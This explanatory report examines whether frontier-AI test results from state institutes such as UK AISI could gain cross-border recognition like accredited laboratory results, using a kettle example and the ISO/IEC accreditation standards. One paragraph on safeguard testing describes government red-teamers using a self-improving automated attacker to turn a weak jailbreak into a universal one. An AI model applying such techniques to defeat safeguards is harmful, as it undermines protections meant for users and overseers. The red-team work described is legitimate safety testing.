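# Accredited laboratories and state AI institutes as assessors of frontier AI: whose test results can other countries recognise?

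## What is the difference between an accredited laboratory and a state AI institute?

An accredited laboratory is a testing organisation that an outside body has examined and found competent and impartial for a named kind of test. A state AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually with the agreement of the companies that build them. The two differ in why outsiders should trust their results. An accredited laboratory relies on its accreditation, which accreditation bodies in other countries have agreed in advance to treat as equivalent to their own. A state institute relies on its government's mandate and its staff's reputation, and no such agreement covers its tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

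In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected partners. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model and published the results within six days of the announcement. Authorities in the European Union had no such access. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model.

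ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got a later version, Mythos 5, after months of negotiation. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming on 10 September that the agency "is testing it now". UK AISI had already run Mythos 5 on simulated corporate networks in late July, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes.

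So an EU authority that wanted to know how dangerous Mythos was could rely on a British result, or wait for access and run its own test. ENISA had other reasons to want such models, so its testing is not pure duplication. It had used an OpenAI model to search the code of an EU project and found four flaws, one of them serious, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. But Clubic also reports that the agency is building a test platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Such a platform would let the EU repeat British work. Whether it needs to depends on how competent the British testers are, whether they have a stake in the outcome, and whether other testers using their method would get the same result. These things are hard to judge from outside, but countries have a standard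 way of checking them for most manufactured goods.

### The vocabulary, with a kettle

Conformity assessment means showing, by testing, inspection or certification, whether something meets stated requirements. It can be applied to a product, a process, a claim, a set of data or an organisation. These definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations.

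Suppose a company wants to sell an electric kettle, and a safety standard limits how hot the handle may get. A laboratory boils water in the kettle, measures the handle as the standard prescribes, and reports 48 °C (an invented figure). This is testing, which means determining a characteristic of an object according to a procedure. The definition doesn't include a pass mark, which will matter for AI. A laboratory can do a flawless test and leave someone else to decide whether 48 °C is too hot.

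Inspection involves more judgement. An inspector examines kettles at the factory and decides whether they meet detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones such as "free of sharp edges". Certification is a third party's written statement that the kettle meets the standard. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes it as assurance from an independent body. The certification body can rely on the laboratory's report instead of testing the kettle itself.

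Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory is competent and impartial for a named scope of work, such as heating tests on household appliances. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the US, makes this finding after examining the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories. People often confuse accreditation with certification, which is about the thing assessed rather than the assessor. An accredited laboratory's report on a kettle can be excellent even if it shows that the handle gets dangerously hot. Accreditation also covers only the named scope, so accreditation for testing kettles is no evidence that a laboratory can test a language model.

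Accreditation helps with trade because accreditation bodies also check one another under a recognition arrangement, whose aim UKAS sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over management of the arrangement on 1 January 2026, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures.

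### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC also classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the object being assessed. A manufacturer that measures its own kettle is carrying out a first-party assessment. A hotel chain that tests a sample before buying ten thousand kettles is carrying out a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the kettle. A third-party assessor is independent of the manufacturer and has no user interest.

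A developer's tests of its own AI model are first-party. Tests by an outside evaluator that the developer hires are harder to classify. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an external body's work still counts as first-party if that body acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. Payment alone therefore does not make the evaluator's work first-party, but a contract that lets the developer steer the tests or rewrite the findings might.

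State institutes are harder still to classify. UK AISI resembles a third party in that Anthropic does not control it. But ISO/IEC list regulators that implement product legislation and central government purchasing bodies among the organisations that represent users' interests, and so carry out second-party assessments. UK AISI is not a regulator, though it belongs to a government that has its own uses for these models. The US centre is closer to a second party. A notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes a memorandum with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. Because the labels apply to activities rather than organisations, one institute could carry out both third-party and second-party tests.

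Impartiality and independence are also different. ISO/IEC defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome of an assessment, which can be understood as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority. A state-owned laboratory is not independent of the state, but it may have no stake in whether a kettle handle passes a temperature test. A private laboratory may have a large stake in the result if one manufacturer supplies most of its income. Ownership alone therefore does not determine whether a government institute or a private evaluator is independent or impartial.

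### Recognising a result and recognising a decision

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines *recognition* (2013) as acknowledging that a result provided by another person or body is valid. The result may be a report, a certificate or a finding that the product failed. Acceptance goes a step further. ONAC, Colombia's national accreditation body, defines it on its site as using the result.

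A government that recognises a test result still makes its own decision about the product. Suppose one country limits kettle handles to 50 °C and its neighbour limits them to 45 °C. The neighbour can fully accept a test report that a kettle's handle reached 48 °C and still ban the kettle.

The Mythos case shows the same separation. Two days after UK AISI published its test results, the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the heightened cyber risk and what to do about it. The EU could have accepted the test results without adopting the British government's decision on how to respond. It also has different decisions available. Farrell criticises the British response for lacking regulatory enforcement power. The European Commission has had such power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and can run its own evaluations and request corrective measures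 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). In June, the US government made another kind of decision when it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5, which a foreign authority could think wrong even if it trusted every American measurement of the model.

Testing is harder to separate from policy for frontier AI than for kettles, because designing the test already involves some policy choices. Martino Lena argues that deciding what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing amounts to taking a position, and that developers rarely have to disclose that these are choices. She is writing about developers, but a state institute has to make the same choices. An authority that relies on the institute's result also adopts some of these choices, and would want to see them written down.

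People already rely on these results informally. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the EU access to its GPT-5.5 model while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* assessed the offer using UK AISI's scores. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos passed 68.6%. The article concluded that Europeans could now protect themselves as well as they could have done with Mythos. A gap of under three points is weak support for that conclusion, and the institute itself said only that GPT-5.5 "may be" the strongest model it had tested. The article also inferred protection in practice from skill in attack tasks. The figures reached Brussels without any requirement that someone check either inference.

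### The institutes and the private evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release and shares its findings with the UK and allied governments. It also publishes many of its testing tools, including the software package Inspect, so that outsiders can build on its work. Its access to models depends on the developers' consent. Anthropic reportedly did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, for pre-release testing, but gave it to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

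The US centre, part of NIST within the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its primary role stayed "more or less the same", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a presidential order of late September that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the order gives both terms the same definition, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and it assesses foreign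 models. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Commerce Department had already given CAISI this task, which nobody would expect a laboratory that tests kettles to have.

Private evaluators are non-governmental organisations, some commercial and some non-profit, that test AI models or audit the companies that build them. The best known hold no accreditation for this work. They may work for a developer, alongside a government or independently, and NIST says CAISSI is to make voluntary agreements with both developers and evaluators. Demand for private evaluators may grow. TechRadar reports that in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House that include independent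 external audits, but a commitment to an audit does not settle who is qualified to carry it out.

### What they produce

Most of what the state institutes publish about frontier models is capability findings, which describe what a model can do under given conditions. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was "a step up over previous frontier models" and the first to complete, without human help, all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. The institute added that it could not say with certainty whether the model could break into well-defended systems. In ISO/IEC terms this is testing, but not yet a demonstration of conformity, because no stated requirement set how many of the 32 steps a model may complete.

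Safeguard findings come from testers trying to defeat the protections that a developer puts around a model, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that kept improving its own attacks, and turned a weak jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) into an effective universal one. A successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the result depends on how skilled the attackers were and how long they had. A second laboratory with better attackers could honestly report the opposite result.

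An audit opinion is a judgement on whether a developer's organisation or procedures meet requirements, for instance whether the company tested a model as its own safety policy requires. ISO/IEC specify that the requirements must exist before the audit starts, which makes an audit opinion the closest of these outputs to ordinary conformity assessment. It also means that the opinion can be no more demanding than those requirements, so a developer could pass by meeting a lax policy it wrote itself.

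This raises the separate questions of whether state institutes can fit an accreditation model, given their place inside governments and the tests they run, and whether accredited private evaluators could do the institutes' work. Even if an institute met every requirement for a laboratory, it might still do things that no private body could take over, because a developer or a government would not give a private body the access.

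## How does a test report from one country come to be accepted in another?

Two conditions must be met for a test report from one country to be accepted in another. The two countries' accreditation bodies must treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, and the authority receiving the report must have a law, contract or policy under which it relies on those accreditations. A worldwide network of accreditation bodies oversees equivalence, and its members check one another extensively, but each government decides on legal acceptance.

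Suppose a Czech laboratory tested the kettle with the 48 °C handle, and the manufacturer now wants to sell the kettle abroad. The laboratory is hypothetical, but the accreditation bodies above it are real.

### From the laboratory to the top of the network

A foreign official who receives the report cannot watch the test, so the first thing to look for is an accreditation symbol. A report that carries one is called an endorsed report. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which ran the laboratory side of the network until the end of 2025, wrote rules that let laboratories use these symbols on letterheads, advertisements and quotations as well as on reports (ILAC, 2018), so readers can easily assume a symbol covers more than it does. The accreditation covers only the work listed in the laboratory's scope of accreditation, which normally names the products, the properties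 measured and the methods. The Czech laboratory's scope might include heating tests on household appliances but not tests for radio interference. If the laboratory puts both results in one report, it has to mark the interference result as outside its accreditation.

The Czech Accreditation Institute (CAI) decides what goes on that list. Its assessors visit the laboratory and check its work against ISO/IEC 17025. They check whether the technicians know how to do this particular test, whether the thermometers are calibrated against a reliable reference, and whether the laboratory has worked out how far off its 48 °C might be. They also check its impartiality, for instance whether the sales department could pressure the technicians. Finally, they look at its results in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares the answers. If the laboratory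 reports 48 °C and all the others report 55 °C, it has to explain the difference.

Assessment continues after a laboratory is accredited. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, limits an accreditation cycle to five years and requires the body to assess a sample of the laboratory's scope at least every two years. If the laboratory keeps failing to meet the requirements, CAI can suspend or withdraw its accreditation, or remove individual tests from its scope. A suspended laboratory can still carry out tests, but it may not issue endorsed reports for those covered by the suspension. Its earlier reports do not lapse automatically, though a buyer would want to know what went wrong and when.

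Peer evaluation gives the official a reason to trust CAI. Staff from other accreditation bodies examine CAI against ISO/IEC 17011, checking that it has competent assessors and does not itself sell the services it accredits. They also go along to watch its assessments. UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network* describes how the British body is evaluated. Every four years a multinational team of more than ten evaluators reviews its policies, procedures and services, and spends at least a week on site. The last evaluation finished in November 2024 and the next is due in November 2028.

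In Europe, the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of national accreditation bodies, organises peer evaluations. It has 47 members, 44 of which have signed its regional recognition agreement, according to its *EA Report to IAF/ILAC and Regions* (2025). EA planned 16 peer evaluations for 2025, including "extraordinary" evaluations of the Italian and Croatian bodies. In June 2025 it suspended the membership of San Marino's accreditation body for almost three months because that body no longer met the conditions of membership.

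An accreditation body's recognition has a scope too. Global ACI's *Signature Sheet, Global-ACI Mutual Recognition Arrangement* (2026) lists ten activities for CAI with a date for each, including testing under ISO/IEC 17025 (November 2000), inspection (October 2012) and the production of reference materials (April 2020). Re-evaluation can shrink this scope. If CAI lost its recognition for testing, future reports from every Czech testing laboratory would immediately lose their international standing, even if the laboratory had done nothing wrong.

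These entries name standards rather than products, so "Testing ISO/IEC 17025" covers kettles, drinking water and, in principle, language models. If CAI one day accredited a laboratory for a test of language models, the other signatories would not need a new agreement to treat that accreditation as equivalent. They could therefore be vouching for a kind of assessment that no peer evaluator had watched CAI carry out. ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditation body to make sure it has the competence before it enters a new field, and the system relies heavily on that requirement until the next peer evaluation.

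At the top, Global ACI recognises six regional cooperations, for Europe, the Americas, the Asia-Pacific, Africa, southern Africa and the Arab countries. Its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) confirms that they continue to support the peer evaluations. The regional cooperations are also evaluated every four years, according to *International recognition* by IAAC, the cooperation for the Americas. EA's turn was due to begin by July 2026. Nobody from Global ACI needs to visit the Czech laboratory, because the network relies on the checks already made: CAI's assessors checked the laboratory, EA's evaluators checked CAI, and other evaluators checked EA.

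Accreditation bodies have a good reason to evaluate each other strictly, since a lax member devalues everyone's accreditations. They also have a reason to be lenient, because each evaluator works for a body that will itself be evaluated in a year or two. In the first half of 2025, EA decided on five bodies, those of Greece, Croatia, Latvia, Norway and the UK, and all five remained signatories. This could be because the bodies were competent or because their peers were lenient. The extraordinary evaluations and the San Marino suspension are some evidence that EA acts between regular rounds, but they don't show how many weak laboratories are accredited.

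### Two arrangements become one

Laboratory accreditors have met internationally since October 1977, when they held a conference in Copenhagen that ILAC's *From the Chair* counts as the organisation's first. Recognition began with regional arrangements. The Asia-Pacific cooperation, APAC, traces its arrangement to one for laboratories signed in 1997 and another signed in 1998. ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* dates the worldwide arrangements to 2000, with ILAC running the one for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) running the one for certification bodies. However, the Czech signature sheet dates CAI's recognition for certifying management systems to September 1999.

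The two organisations agreed in 2019 to form a single body, Global ACI, and registered it in New Zealand in December 2024. By its second General Assembly, in Bangkok in October 2025, it had 159 members, including all six regional cooperations (ILAC, *Second General Assembly of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated marks major progress*, 2025). The assembly accepted the newly approved full members and the regions as signatories of the new arrangement, so they did not have to start again when Global ACI took over in January 2026 (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions*, 2025).

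European accreditation bodies nearly stayed out of Global ACI. *Possible agreement between GLOBAC and 41 WTO Member States*, from the German accreditation body DAkkS, describes hard negotiations over the new organisation's statutes and a "looming fragmentation" of the system. In May 2026, European Accreditation (2026) reported that a revised constitution met its two concerns. The text would give national law precedence over Global ACI's requirements and require Global ACI to stay out of market competition. Members were to vote on it on 18 June. DAkkS, the accreditation body of Europe's largest economy, had sent a letter of intent but had not joined the arrangement, which is meant to work worldwide. It attended the April meetings in Prague as an observer, and the decision on joining lay with the federal economics ministry (DAkkS, 2026). In the meantime, it could keep using the old ILAC and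 IAF logos.

The old logos also remain in use, though their owners are no longer active, because their replacement has been delayed. Global ACI designed a new mark for reports and certificates and planned to introduce it country by country as registrations came through. The Prague meeting concluded that a staggered introduction could confuse people and put some assessors at a competitive disadvantage, so it paused the introduction, with a decision expected in October, according to UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2026). The mark was still unavailable in August, according to *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body. The delay makes little difference to the kettle, because a report with the old ILAC mark remains valid. The old marks are likely to end on 1 January 2029 or later, according to ANAB's *The Transition to Global ACI*.

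### What the signatories promise

The parties to the arrangement are accreditation bodies. No government signs it. The ILAC version that Global ACI took over sets out their duties in some detail, and the wording deserves a close look. Under the text that ILAC (2022) published, each signatory

- recognises an accreditation by another signatory as equivalent to one of its own, within the scope for which the arrangement covers them both;
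- accepts endorsed reports from the other's laboratories, for its own purposes, on the same basis as reports from laboratories it accredited itself;
- recommends and promotes the acceptance of such reports by users in its economy;
- investigates complaints from other signatories about reports from its laboratories.

It also has to supply evaluators for the peer evaluations and give notice of changes that affect its ability to meet the requirements.

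"For its own purposes" covers only the accreditation body's own work. Suppose NATA is assessing an Australian laboratory whose thermometer was calibrated by an accredited Czech laboratory. NATA has to accept the Czech calibration certificate as it would an Australian one. But an Australian safety regulator that receives the kettle report is a separate organisation and has not signed the arrangement. NATA's only obligation to its Czech counterpart in that case is to recommend the report.

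The text also rules out any binding effect in domestic or international law. A signatory can leave on three months' notice. On the signature sheets of both the ILAC and Global ACI versions, the parties agree to abide by the terms "to the best of our ability".

The slogan "accredited once, accepted everywhere" is only partly true. ILAC's text calls it a free-trade goal, and European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition* prints it but then explains that signatories "can" recognise a report from an accredited assessor. The "accredited once" part holds up reasonably well, since NATA regards the Czech laboratory as competent without accrediting it again, but acceptance everywhere is an aspiration because it is mostly regulators and buyers who decide whether to accept a report.

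### When a regulator has to accept the report

Accreditation bodies therefore ask governments to write the arrangement into their rules. In April 2026, Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offered regulators a model clause requiring results to come from an assessor accredited by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". DAkkS holds that only a reference in the law of a WTO member, or in the contracts behind a voluntary scheme, can lead to mutual recognition.

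Countries can therefore treat the same Czech report quite differently. In a country that has adopted the model clause for kettles, the official checks that CAI is a signatory for testing and that the laboratory's scope includes heating tests, then accepts the report.

Within the EU the law does more. Article 11(2) of Regulation 765/2008 obliges national authorities to recognise the equivalence of accreditation bodies that have passed peer evaluation, and to accept the attestations of the assessors they accredit. DAkkS cites the article on its accreditation certificates. A Polish authority could not turn down the Czech report on the ground that the laboratory lacks a Polish accreditation. It could still buy a kettle and test it, and if the handle burned people the report would not protect the manufacturer. (For kettles, EU law lets manufacturers declare conformity themselves, so the report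 would mostly serve as evidence in their files.)

An American employer who wants the kettle for the staff kitchen would find it harder to rely on the Czech laboratory's report. For much electrical equipment, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, relies on approval by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", and OSHA itself decides which laboratories qualify. Accreditation by CAI, or even by the American body ANAB, does not put a laboratory on OSHA's list. The Czech laboratory could apply to OSHA, or the manufacturer could pay a laboratory on the list to assess the kettle again. The arrangement exists to prevent this kind of duplication, but requiring it does not break any commitment made under the arrangement.

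A regulator can also refuse a laboratory whose competence nobody disputes. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio equipment, voted to stop recognising test laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control. This applies even to accredited laboratories, because the Commission objects to who owns or controls them.

### Agreements between governments

Governments that want more certainty can bind themselves by treaty. In a traditional mutual recognition agreement, each government designates assessors on its own territory, and the other government commits to accepting their results. The assessors apply the importing country's rules, so neither side has to change its safety standards or approve of the other's. A Czech laboratory designated for the American market, for example, would test kettles against American requirements.

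The EU and the United States concluded a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 (the US government's copy is titled *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*). Under its preamble, recognition depends on each side getting an assurance of conformity equivalent to the one its own procedures offer. Annexes applied this to six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational craft, manufacturing practice for medicines, and medical devices.

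The annexes for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility worked, allowing European bodies to assess equipment for the American market and American bodies to assess it for the European market. The annex for recreational craft, a small sector, also came into operation.

The annex on electrical safety failed. OSHA held that American law required it to decide for itself which laboratories were good enough, so a European government's designation was not enough. The Europeans had expected designation to mean almost the same as acceptance, and the EU eventually suspended the annex. The annex on medical devices never fully moved past the stage in which the two sides were supposed to build confidence in each other's assessors.

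The medicines annex stalled too, but the two sides later rescued it. It covered factory inspections and, unlike the other annexes, involved inspectors who worked for governments. Each side would rely on the other's inspectorates instead of sending its own inspectors across the Atlantic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to be convinced that each EU country's inspectorate was as good as its own, and for years it was not convinced. In 2012 Congress gave the agency clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. A revised annex took effect in 2017, after officials had observed how the inspectorates were run and audited. By July 2019, more than twenty years after the original signature, the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of every member state for human medicines.

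The sectors probably differed partly because of what their regulators were already used to. The Federal Communications Commission was opening equipment certification to private bodies at home at about the time of the agreement, so accepting European ones was a small further step. OSHA and the FDA would have had to give up a judgement they regarded as their own, and the agreement did not make them do so.

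The medicines annex is the closest of the six to the AI institutes' situation, because it also involves government bodies whose findings another government might want to use. The regulators examined each other directly, so they didn't need accreditation, but each side did need a published standard of good manufacturing practice that its inspectorate visibly enforced.

Some countries accept each other's product rules as well as each other's tests. *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, an OECD paper on regulatory cooperation, studies the 1998 agreement alongside the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Under the Trans-Tasman arrangement, goods that can be lawfully sold in one country can, with some exceptions, be sold in the other. The kettle would then need to meet only one country's limit for handles. This takes much more trust than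 accepting a foreign measurement, because each country also accepts the other's judgement of what temperature is safe. A designation agreement is more realistic for most pairs of countries. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, making the admission of foreign assessors depend on an agreement with their home country.

### What the WTO rules require

WTO members without such an agreement still have obligations to each other under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement). When a country assesses imports itself, Article 5 requires it to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones in a comparable situation. Its procedures may not be stricter than it needs for adequate confidence that the product conforms. Where international guides for assessment exist, it normally has to base its procedures on them.

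Article 6 requires governments to accept results from abroad "whenever possible", even where the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives an equivalent assurance of conformity. They may first want to consult about whether the foreign assessors are competent. They must take into account verified compliance with international guides, for instance through accreditation, as an indication of technical competence. The Article also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements and to let foreign assessors take part in their procedures.

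So a government that rejected the Czech report without reading it would have a weak case. Its case would be much stronger if it had read the report, considered the accreditation and explained why it was not satisfied. The words "whenever possible" and "satisfied" give the importing government a lot of discretion, though another member can challenge its reasons in WTO dispute settlement.

Under Article 9, governments should set up and join international systems of conformity assessment wherever practicable. The kettle manufacturer may be able to use one of these, the CB Scheme, which the IEC runs for electrical products. Certification bodies in the participating countries accept each other's test reports as a basis for their own certificates, and retest mainly where national requirements differ. A government may rely on such a system only to the extent that the system complies with Articles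 5 and 6.

The agreement relaxes these duties for national security in several places. Under Article 5, a country can depart from international guides if it explains, on request, that they are inappropriate for reasons such as national security. It can also skip the usual advance notice of a new procedure if it faces an urgent security problem. Article 10 lets it withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The preamble adds that no country should be prevented from taking measures necessary to protect those interests. The agreement has no general security exception like Article XXI of the GATT, the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, and lawyers disagree about how far the GATT exception applies to it.

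The TBT Agreement may not apply to frontier AI at all, even before its exceptions are considered. It covers products, meaning goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. It also defines a conformity assessment procedure as one used to determine whether a product fulfils requirements in technical regulations or standards. UK AISI's findings on Mythos do not establish this, since there was no requirement for the model to meet. On that reading, Article 6 does not oblige the European Commission to accept the British result, and the British government has no ground for complaint under it if the Commission prefers to run the test again.

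## Does the accreditation model exclude government laboratories?

The accreditation model does not exclude government laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025 contains a note specifically for them, and many hold accreditation. The standard addresses who could influence a result, whether a ministry or a private owner, and what the laboratory does to prevent that influence.

### What the laboratory standard requires

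IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), a form for assessing laboratories in the IEC's certification schemes, reproduces the requirements clause by clause. A laboratory must not let "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise its impartiality. It must continually look for risks to its impartiality, including those arising from its staff's relationships, and show how it removes or reduces each one. According to a note, a relationship that threatens impartiality can come from ownership, governance, management, personnel, shared resources, finances, contracts or marketing. Ownership is only one of these possible sources, and under the clause such a relationship does not necessarily create a risk.

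If a ministry owned both a kettle factory and the laboratory that tested its kettles, the laboratory would have to show what prevents the factory's managers from influencing the test report. A private laboratory whose sister company makes kettles would have to show the same.

The phrase "other pressures" is broad enough to include pressure from a minister who wants a particular result. But the standard does not require a specific safeguard, such as a fixed term for the laboratory's director, so assessors have to judge whether the laboratory's own precautions would work. This is difficult because a minister's phone call may leave no record, whereas a sales commission usually does.

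A laboratory must also be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, that is legally responsible for its work. Under the note for government laboratories, a laboratory counts as a legal entity because of its governmental status, so an institute inside a ministry would not have to become a company before applying. It would have to define in writing its place in the ministry and the authority of everyone who manages, performs or checks work that affects results. A foreign official would want that document to show who can change a finding or hold back a report.

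Confidentiality is more awkward for a state institute. A laboratory must make legally enforceable commitments about all the information it obtains or creates during its work. It must treat that information as proprietary unless the customer publishes it or agrees to its release, and it must tell the customer in advance what it intends to make public. If a law or contract requires it to release confidential information, it must notify the customer unless the law forbids that.

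Much therefore depends on who the customer is. *NIST Handbook 150* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) defines the customer as whoever engages the laboratory's services. When a developer lends a model to a state institute, the customer could be the developer or the government. If the developer is the customer, the institute needs its consent or a legal basis before passing findings to an intelligence agency or an allied government. If the government is the customer, the developer has to protect its secrets by contract. The standard can accommodate either arrangement, as long as someone has decided which one applies.

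### Stricter rules for inspection bodies

ISO/IEC 17025 does not sort laboratories by how independent they are, although ISO/IEC 17020 does this for inspection bodies. The inspection standard would become relevant if an AI institute went beyond measuring a model and used professional judgement to decide whether the model met a general requirement, such as being "adequately safeguarded".

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 defined three types of inspection body. Type A bodies were independent of everyone with an interest in the items they inspected. Type B bodies inspected only for their own parent organisation. Type C bodies belonged to organisations that designed, made or used such items, but could inspect for outsiders too. The 2026 edition replaces B and C with a single category, "Type non-A", according to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026).

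A government body can be Type A. In March 2014 the inspection committee of European Accreditation considered a state body with the power to fine the people it inspected. The committee saw no obstacle to Type A status, though the body had to treat this power as a risk to its impartiality. The same month, the committee found that an organisation that fills gas cylinders and also inspects them could not be Type A, because it supplies the items it inspects and benefits when they pass.

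The new edition may make the first of these answers harder to defend. A Type A body must be independent of "the parties involved", and NATA notes that these now include purchasers and regulators. NATA treats this as clarifying the requirement, not changing it. But an inspectorate that imposes fines looks a lot like a regulator, and accreditation bodies may disagree about whether it can meet a requirement to be independent of regulators.

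AI evaluators would also have difficulty with the rule that a Type A body may not use the items it inspects "or similar competitive items", or belong to a legal entity that does. A department that uses one company's chatbot while its institute inspects another company's model would seem to break this rule, as would a private evaluator whose staff write code with AI models. The 2012 edition made an exception for items that an inspection body needed for its own operations, and almost any AI evaluator would need a similar exception.

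An evaluator that does not meet the Type A requirements can still hold accreditation as a non-A body. Its parent organisation must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities. The person who designs or maintains an item must not inspect it, unless the inspection scheme's rules explicitly allow this and it does not compromise the inspection results.

### Government laboratories that hold accreditation

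The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), a US government accreditation body run by NIST, accepts applications from federal, state and local government laboratories. NIST's *Impartiality* (2022) lists these alongside commercial laboratories, universities and manufacturers' in-house laboratories. If a manufacturer's own laboratory can obtain accreditation, government ownership is unlikely to disqualify a laboratory.

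NVLAP (2011) describes one group of government laboratories that it accredits, the US state laboratories for weights and measures. These laboratories calibrate the reference weights used to check shop scales, so a state can own both the laboratory and the agency that enforces the rules, though it gains little if a 5 kg weight is wrong. NVLAP was more concerned about a conflict within NIST, whose Office of Weights and Measures trains the state laboratories' staff and helps them comply with ISO/IEC 17025. This could count as consultancy by the same agency that accredits them. NVLAP therefore keeps the office's staff out of assessments of state laboratories and does not let its own staff help the laboratories prepare. The two programmes share proficiency tests to spare the laboratories duplicate work, but NVLAP analyses the results itself.

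The US Food and Drug Administration has a more obvious interest in its laboratories' results, because it enforces the law on the food and medicines they analyse. A2LA, a private American body, accredits these field laboratories. As an outside check, American law generally lets the owner of a sampled product ask for part of the official sample and have someone else analyse it.

Police laboratories are probably the hardest case, because their parent organisation wants to solve the crime. In England and Wales a statutory code requires accreditation for much forensic work, whether a police force or a company carries it out. Laboratories can reduce bias by not telling examiners irrelevant details, such as whether the suspect has confessed. The defence can also hire its own expert.

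An EU framework decision of 2009 also requires police authorities to consider DNA and fingerprint results from accredited laboratories in other member states as reliable as those from accredited domestic laboratories, but leaves courts free to assess the evidence. So governments already recognise each other's results from state laboratories with a security function, although methods for DNA and fingerprint work are far more settled than those for AI testing.

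Accreditation doesn't guarantee that government laboratories behave well. In 2021 the accreditation body ANAB withdrew the accreditation of Washington, D.C.'s public crime laboratory after concluding that the laboratory had concealed information from it. ANAB acted only after outside experts working for prosecutors had questioned the laboratory's firearms findings.

### The separation rule, and NIST

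Accreditation bodies must avoid conflicts of interest too. Under ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO/IEC, 2017), neither an accreditation body nor any other part of the same legal entity may offer services that affect the accreditation body's impartiality. These include testing, calibration, inspection, certification and consultancy. If the Czech Accreditation Institute sold kettle tests, it would have a reason to judge competing laboratories harshly, and if it sold advice, it would end up assessing that advice.

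A more lenient rule applies when an accreditation body is linked to a separate body that offers these services. It must then have

- different top management;
- different people making the accreditation decisions;
- a distinctly different name, logo and symbols;
- effective mechanisms to prevent influence on the outcome of any accreditation.

It matters which rule applies to NVLAP, because NIST sells calibrations and reference materials and also tests AI models. If NVLAP and the rest of NIST were parts of one legal entity, these services could put NVLAP in breach. In 2011 NVLAP argued, relying on a note in the 2004 edition of ISO/IEC 17011, that its governmental status made it a legal entity and that every other part of the government was a related body. The 2017 edition still deems governmental accreditation bodies to be legal entities, but its clause on linked bodies does not mention other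 parts of government, so the argument now rests partly on inference.

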